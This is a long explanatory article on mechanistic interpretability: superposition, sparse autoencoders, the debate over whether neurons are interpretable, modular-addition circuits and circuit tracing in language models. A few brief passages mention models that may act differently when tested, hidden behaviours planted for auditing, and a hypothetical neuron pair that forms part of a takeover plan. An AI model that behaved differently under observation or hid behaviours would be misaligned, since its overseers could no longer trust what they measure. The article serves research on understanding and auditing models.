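The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares our position with AI to that of engineers who knew only that steam engines worked, and mechanistic interpretability to the research that led to thermodynamics. Jang's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* adds vaccines before germ theory and selective breeding before genetics. These examples show that using something without a theory is normal, but they are weaker evidence that a theory will follow, because people tend to remember the cases where one did. Anaesthesia, for example, has been used for 180 years without a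 settled theory of how it works.

Steam was also easier to study than language models because its behaviour did not change. Water boiled the same way for Newcomen and for Carnot, so a measurement from one decade was still valid in the next. Companies replace language models every few months, and a finding about one model's neurons may not apply to its successor. Researchers can keep a copy with fixed weights and repeat a run exactly, which Watt could not do with an engine, but they may then be explaining a model that few people still use. If a company replaces a model and keeps its name, customers may rely on the old model's record, much as the navy did with its "lime juice". Measuring a steam engine also does not change how it runs, whereas some language models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave differently.

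Localisation may also be harder. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers had strong evidence that some models stored a concept in one part, yet could alter the models' knowledge of it by changing another. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that AI models are complex systems, with countless weak connections among huge numbers of components, and that explaining them part by part is the wrong aim. Carnot's example offers some hope, since he found a law without following the parts. But even if we learned from such a law what no neural network can do, a bank might still be unable to explain why its model refused a particular loan.

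The comparison also leaves out how long people can safely wait for an explanation. Carnot's book appeared 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Mine owners wasted a great deal of coal in the meantime, but the engine they didn't fully understand could only pump water. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants researchers to understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems "reach an overwhelming level of power".

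## What do the parts of a trained network represent?

Hodgkin and Huxley could explain the nerve impulse once they had separated the sodium current from the potassium current. Explaining a neural network in the same way requires deciding what its parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates because each one produces a single number that researchers can record. That number may represent something recognizable, such as how much a patch of a photograph looks like a wheel.

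InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A few years later, a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata studied its neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it most, and they generated images by adjusting the pixels of random noise to activate it as strongly as possible. This made many neurons easy to describe. Some responded to curves, and a neuron for cars used input from neurons for wheels and windows in earlier layers.

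But one neuron was active for cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020 it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that cats and cars had no relevant feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". This neuron's activity doesn't show whether the photograph is of a cat or a car. If most neurons were like this, a list of what each one responds to would explain very little.

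### Five features in two neurons

A network might mix unrelated features because it has fewer neurons than features to store. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this idea, called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it with an example of two neurons that represent five concepts.

Suppose that the concepts are whales, violins, tax, fog and cheese, and that the two neurons can take negative values. If we draw neuron A's value along one axis and neuron B's along the other, the five concepts can sit at the corners of a regular pentagon:

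| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Whales | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tax | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Fog | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Cheese | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To find out whether a feature is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's row in the table and adds the results. It then subtracts 0.31, rescales, and replaces a negative value with zero:

$$\hat x_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w_i\cdot h - 0.31}{0.69}\right)$$

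In this formula, h is the pair of activations and w_i is the row for feature i. For a passage about violins, h is (0.31, 0.95). The multiplication gives 1 for violins, 0.31 for whales and tax, and −0.81 for fog and cheese. After the subtraction, the value for violins is 1 and the other four values are 0, so the network has stored five features in two neurons and read one back without error.

The network makes errors when two features occur together. For a passage about a tax on whales, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59). Whales and tax both come out as 0 and violins as 0.45, so the network misses both real features and detects violins, which aren't in the passage.

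Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features turns up independently in 1% of passages, two or more occur together in only about one passage in a thousand. A two-neuron network that gave each neuron a single feature would avoid these collisions, but it would leave out three features, and about 3% of passages would contain at least one of them. If each feature turned up in half of all passages, however, two or more would occur together in 81% of them. The Anthropic researchers found this pattern when they trained small networks. When features were always present, a two-neuron network represented the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

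Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. Neuron A, for example, has the same value for violins and for cheese. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, a distinction that *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes in its title. Suppose a network stores only whales, as (0.7, 0.7), and violins, as (0.7, −0.7). Neuron A responds to both, yet the network has as many neurons as features, and the two features don't interfere. So a neuron that responds to cats and cars doesn't prove that the network stores more features than it has neurons.

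### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features like this, researchers have to find the corners of the pentagon without knowing how many there are or what they stand for. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained on the activations of the first.

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place in it. Each token gives a list x of, say, 1,000 numbers.
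2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f, perhaps 16,000 numbers. Each number is the strength of one candidate feature and can't be negative.
3. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f. Each candidate feature has its own direction, a list of 1,000 numbers, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths.
4. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt list accurate while keeping the strengths small.
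5. Researchers then read the passages in which each feature is strongest and try to name it.

In symbols, the autoencoder calculates

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The W's and b's are the autoencoder's weights and constants. The first term of L is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on active features, and the researchers choose its size, λ. They also keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the directions as a dictionary of features, and f as the record of which features are active and how strongly.

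The activations for the violin passage were (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder could rebuild them exactly with two features, one for neuron A at strength 0.31 and one for neuron B at strength 0.95, or with a single violin feature at strength 1. The penalty is 1.26λ for the two features and λ for the single one, so training favours the violin feature.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from a small language model with 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and legal language. The next year they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's commercial models. When they held it at a high value, the model kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote and didn't just appear in its activations.

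The method's failures mostly follow from its formula. Both terms concern the recorded activations, not what the model later does with them. Researchers also choose the number of features. In the 2023 experiment, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data in letters and digits) became three features when the dictionary was larger. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it leaves them with no natural dictionary size to stop at.

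A broad feature can also fail to respond to some of the cases it seems to cover. Suppose one feature responds to words beginning with S and another to the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder incurs a smaller penalty if the "short" feature represents both the word and its first letter while the broad feature stays inactive. Researchers found this exact case in 2024. Someone who used the broad feature to detect words beginning with S would miss some of them without any warning.

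Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, just 30% of the features matched between runs. Both dictionaries may still be useful, but neither can be the list of features that the model uses. Every dictionary also leaves something out. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power.

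### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A few spots in its brain seemed to respond. A scan tests thousands of spots, and if one in a thousand looks active by chance, 8,000 spots will produce about eight false alarms. The apparent activity disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

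*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders, saliency maps (pictures that mark the pixels said to matter most) and even interventions can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Another team trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights, then used an AI system to describe the features and check the descriptions against further text. The usual overall scores were often too similar to show which features came from the trained models.

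A random network can produce sensible features because the text it processes is already orderly. For example, an untrained network might give every token its own random list of numbers. An autoencoder can assign one feature to the list for "whale", and that feature will be active whenever the word appears. The description "mentions of whales" will be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about whales. Random networks may also preserve superposition that is already in the data.

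The most direct control is to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the same network and attribute only the difference to training. Overall scores may not show that difference, so researchers also need measures that separate simple features from learned ones. For example, a feature that responds only to a single token is weaker evidence of learning than one that responds to "whale", "blubber" and a description of a spouting sea animal that doesn't name it.

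Researchers can also compare a feature with a random direction in the trained network. If people find a convincing theme in the top passages for half of all random directions, such a theme is weak evidence for any particular feature. Interventions need the same comparison, since changing a number inside a random network also changes its output. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes a harder test than most, because its description correctly predicted how the model's answers would change. These controls can show that a feature comes from training, but the mismatched dictionaries make clear that they don't show it is the only way to divide up the activations.

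### The cat and car neuron, six years later

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the original evidence. He now works at Goodfire, an American start-up that studies the inside of AI models. He had returned to the pictures for the cat and car neuron and spent a few seconds looking for one thing they had in common. According to an extract in the newsletter thezvi, he decided that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face narrows from ears to chin, and the front of a car can have a similar outline.

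The rereading predicts how the neuron will respond to other pictures. The original pictures alone would be weak evidence for it, because people can find a common theme in almost any two things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron is active for pool tables and foxes' faces, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames also activate it and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. A rival theory that the neuron responds to two eyes or two headlights would not easily explain the pool tables or the flames.

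Cammarata's other evidence from image models bears more directly on superposition. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He then trained a new version of the same size on the same data, adding improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judges 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer to be easily interpretable. If neurons had been mixing features because there were too few neurons to give each feature its own, these improvements should not have helped so much.

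Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition hypothesis were right, we would expect neurons in the smallest networks to combine the largest number of unrelated things. Instead, he found that their neurons were coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into more specific features, but this can't easily settle the question, because an autoencoder with enough features could also split a neuron that detects V shapes into separate features for cats and cars.

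For most of the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron was active for "pr", for strings of base64 and for some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words.

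### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that attracted most attention concern language models. In these models, blocks of neurons alternate with attention components, which move information from one token to another. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, as interpretable. He now says that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, and his preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about 90%. Thezvi points out that the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.

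| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| What counts as one success | A short explanation accounts for over half the variation in a neuron's activity | A neuron has one main meaning | One pole of a neuron has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

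In 2023 GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activity, wrote a short explanation, and then used that explanation to guess the neuron's activity on each token. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, 1.7% of the total. The newer figures measure whether a neuron has one main meaning or job, which is an easier question.

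Cammarata describes a neuron that is strongly active for the *Titanic* and weakly active for other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. The neuron can count as having one main function under the newer standard, but "the *Titanic*" could fail as an explanation under the older one because it doesn't account for any of the weak activity.

The unit also changes in the last column. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. A neuron that went up for violins and down for tax would count as two clean poles, while someone who counted whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

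The two GPT-2 XL figures are the closest to a fair comparison because they concern the same model. The 70% comes from a sample of 500 neurons, which gives it a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way. But both the tools and the question changed between 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better explanations. Scoring the new explanations by the old method could show this.

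Cammarata says much of this himself. He estimates that another 7% or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood, but he warns that the percentages depend on how far into weak activity one looks and on what counts as "one thing". He included a rough number partly because early readers wanted one, but he cares more about why different things share a neuron.

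### Testing the descriptions

Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it made the underlying problems no easier, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata had presented it as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), on 10 November. They studied another Qwen model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. A component called the router chooses which experts to use for each token.

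They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. So most of these neurons' effect on the model's predictions comes from their strong activations, which supports Cammarata's decision to give them more weight than the weak ones.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions. With a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, and a description such as "about ships" could pass the test while missing what the neuron does. Passages written from a description could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, they removed a neuron and replaced its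 strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair.

The paper's claims are more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they judge a neuron mainly by its role in the computation rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. They also compare neurons with random directions, which is the control that the dead salmon example shows is needed.

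Arora, Wu and colleagues had returned to neurons before Goodfire did. Their paper from earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, researchers could skip training a second network. They could also avoid dictionaries that change from run to run, because a model has only one set of neurons.

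*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, one neuron adds "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of them doesn't mention "John", but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

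An incomplete explanation of a network can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap put neurons to practical use in a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons they selected to detect harmful text generally did so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

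### Many clear parts

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why people can disagree. Its history connects "iy" to "do it yourself", but anyone who wants to know what the neuron contributes to a particular answer still has to find out which of the two activated it. Similarly, the John neuron adds the same name to two unrelated facts, which might count as one function or two.

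Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He worries that people can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and most computations involve far more than two neurons.

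The number of unexplained poles is also large. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4% are not yet understood, about 65,000 to 130,000 remain unexplained. They may well be harmless, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, like the secret code in the box with ten digit keys, couldn't assume it was among the labelled poles.

Clear neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model either. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons but passes on their combined output as a list of only 1,600 numbers. Such a list has at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap, as the five features in the pentagon did. Later layers must somehow separate the outputs they use from the rest.

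Another difficulty is the number of neurons involved in processing each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep active to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had found. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need almost 200 days without a break to examine the neurons needed for a single token.

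The same measurements suggest caution about models with experts. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, but each receives only the tokens that the router sends it. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. None of these measurements tests Cammarata's figure of 90%, because a model can use many neurons at once even if each has one job.

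Newsroom America also reports a much lower estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who puts the share of the most advanced models' workings that anyone understands below 0.01%. He thinks the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so his figure is best taken as an expert's judgement. It can still be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because the two men are counting different things. Each neuron can be easy to understand while their joint effect is not, as with the questions in the lender's forest of 500 decision trees. Someone who knows that one neuron responds to pointed shapes and another to socks still has to trace which later neurons use those outputs and what they do with them.

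## Can the computation inside a trained network be recovered?

In a few small networks, researchers have followed the computation from input to output. The best-known example is a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that it subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and looked for its circuit, the connected parts that carry out the computation.

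The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it has just one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, and it scores each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers are at first only labels, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

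### Addition on five dials

If a dial has 113 marks, one for each number from 0 to 112, we can add by turning it, and passing the top subtracts 113. The trained network does something like this on five dials, numbered 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On dial k, the number a sits k × a marks from the top. On dial 14, for example, 50 sits at mark 22, because 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns and 22 marks. The number 80 sits at mark 103. Moving 103 marks on from mark 22 leads to mark 12, where 17 sits, and 17 is 50 + 80 − 113.

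The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. As a increases, both rise and fall in waves, so k is called a frequency. With w_k = 2πk/113, the computation has four steps:

1. The first weights turn a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b) for each frequency.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these using two identities from school trigonometry, in which θ stands for w_k a and φ for w_k b:

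$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

3. The last weights compare the result with every possible answer c by calculating cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right.
4. The network adds up the five frequencies, each with its own weighting α_k:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

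On dial 14, the cosines for 50 and 80 are 0.34 and 0.85, and the sines are 0.94 and −0.53. The identities give a cosine of 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79 and a sine of 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62 for the combined angle, which are the coordinates of mark 12.

One dial would hardly be enough to separate 17 from 25, because they sit next to each other on dial 14, with 25 at mark 11. The table shows how the other dials separate them if we weight all five equally.

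| Possible answer | Dial 14 | Dial 35 | Dial 41 | Dial 42 | Dial 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 33 does, so the correct answer wins comfortably.

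### Checking the account by changing the network

A formula that fits the outputs might describe the wrong mechanism, as with the two networks for the staircase lamp, so Nanda and colleagues also examined the inside of the network. They found the waves in the first weights, the attention layer and the neurons. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. With only five adjustable numbers, the formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million scores.

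They then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss on the task.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the neurons with wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network does worse than guessing, with a loss above the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal chances. Keeping only the parts named in the explanation improves the network's performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The explanation fits single neurons less well, since the remaining 79 did not closely match a formula with one frequency.

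The explanation also revealed gradual progress during training that test results had hidden. The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on new pairs, until its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 rounds, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training and measured how well the network would have done with only the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised the training pairs. The circuit then formed gradually over the next 8,000 rounds, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped when a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights removed the memorised answers. Even so, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

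### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described what looked like a different method for the same task. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks seemed to add angles as Nanda's network does, a method the paper calls the clock algorithm. Others seemed to average the two points on the circle and work out the answer from the midpoint.

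An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can work. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The first two midpoints are on the side towards 2, with the second closer to the centre, and the third is on the opposite side, towards 8. Every answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the clock face, hence the name "pizza".

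The weakness of this method is that numbers directly opposite each other all have the same midpoint. For both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 it is the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores differ for the same reason:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is 1 when a and b are equal and falls to 0 when they are opposite on the circle. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their example network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

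Pizza suits a network of simple neurons because it uses absolute values instead of multiplying one input by another. Two neurons can together compute an absolute value, as in the lamp network that compares its switches. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, then |x| − |y| is roughly the pizza formula's first factor times cos(w_k(a + b)), because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.

To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the correct answer's score depended on the distance between a and b. It did in their example of a pizza network. After they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%. Which method a network learned seemed to depend on attention. Networks that gave every token equal attention tended to learn the pizza method, while those that learned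 where to attend tended to learn the clock method.

Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that scored 100% on new pairs arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the networks without circles for later study, so they had no explanation for most of the networks that had learned the task perfectly.

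The contrast between clock and pizza may also be smaller than it seemed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong's two example networks and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. In a network that adds angles, these neurons should produce points on a circle. In both networks, however, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

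*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both kinds of network as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a few candidates, and combining the frequencies leaves only one.

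On this view, both descriptions can be right at different levels of detail. Researchers mostly agree about the start and end of the computation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle. Researchers still disagree about the middle step, even though this is one of the most studied circuits in the field. The step matters for predicting which sums will fail first if the network is damaged, because pizza, unlike the clock, predicts trouble for numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle.

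### Tracing a language model through a substitute

Nanda's network has one task and 12,769 possible inputs. A language model has countless tasks and far more neurons, so researchers at Anthropic trace one prompt at a time, and they do it in a substitute for the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads what goes into each layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.
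2. They put the transcoder in place of the neurons and leave the attention components as they were. The result is a replacement model.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. They also fix the attention at the values it had in the original. The output now matches exactly.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With everything else fixed, the contributions simply add up. If a_s is the strength of feature s and w_{s→t} is the weight from s to t, then

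$$\text{input to feature } t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

5. They draw the features and contributions as a network of points and arrows called an attribution graph, remove the parts that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

The replacement model relies heavily on the corrections in step 3. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. These cases were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. The graphs are also large. Removing the least important parts typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows can remain.

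The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers check it by changing features in the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the state to find the capital.

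### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Nobody could tell from the training objective whether the model in the earlier shopping-list example carries digits, recalls sums or estimates. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it seems to recall and estimate at the same time. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths lead to 95.

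When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the estimate. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. They cite this mismatch as a warning against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active outside explicit sums, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The model apparently gets the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Studying sums alone would not have revealed that the model uses the same feature for citations.

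These cases are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The quarter is their own rough judgement, based on prompts they chose.

One gap is attention, because the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model completed the abbreviation of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which their method holds fixed.

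The transcoder may also reach the right output by different steps from the network's. Training rewards it for using few features, and its features can skip layers, so it could replace the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin with a direct one. Researchers have seen transcoders do this in a toy network whose real steps they knew. Interventions can expose the mistake, but some are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Lindsey and colleagues hold the early layers fixed while they change a feature, so the effects within those layers automatically match the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer because the method doesn't guarantee those changes.

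### Progress since the first graphs

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend the graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Separately, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied the method to one mechanism. These efforts make it less likely that the results depend on one company's private model.

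*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found waves in Llama like those in the small networks. When asked for the time four hours after 18:00, Llama seems to do ordinary decimal addition, although a dial with 24 marks would be the natural tool. It uses neurons whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Six neurons repeat every 5, and their combined output points roughly towards the remainder when the sum is divided by 5, which is 2 for 18 + 4 = 22. The toy network was therefore a good guide to the kind of part researchers would find in a working language model, but not to which dials the model would use.

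Explaining the whole model is harder than explaining how it handles a single prompt. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could describe the model as a whole. But Ameisen and colleagues found strong weights between features that are never active together and so never affect each other. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together removes many of these, but works poorly for features that suppress others. Keller and Eisenmann concluded in July 2026 that such methods were still far from explaining everything language models do.

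### When several circuits pass the same tests

Even in a network small enough to test completely, researchers may find more than one explanation that works. In small networks, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found several incompatible circuits that each passed the tests for a correct explanation.

We can see how this happens by combining the two lamp networks. Suppose that one network contains both the counting neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the comparing neurons, g₁ and g₂, and that the lamp lights whenever y is above 0.25:

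$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - 2h_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2)$$

If we delete the comparing neurons, y is 0.5 instead of 1 when one switch is up, but the lamp still works in all four positions. The lamp also works if we delete the counting neurons instead. A researcher who stopped after one of these tests would report that the network counts, or that it compares, and would leave out half of the network.

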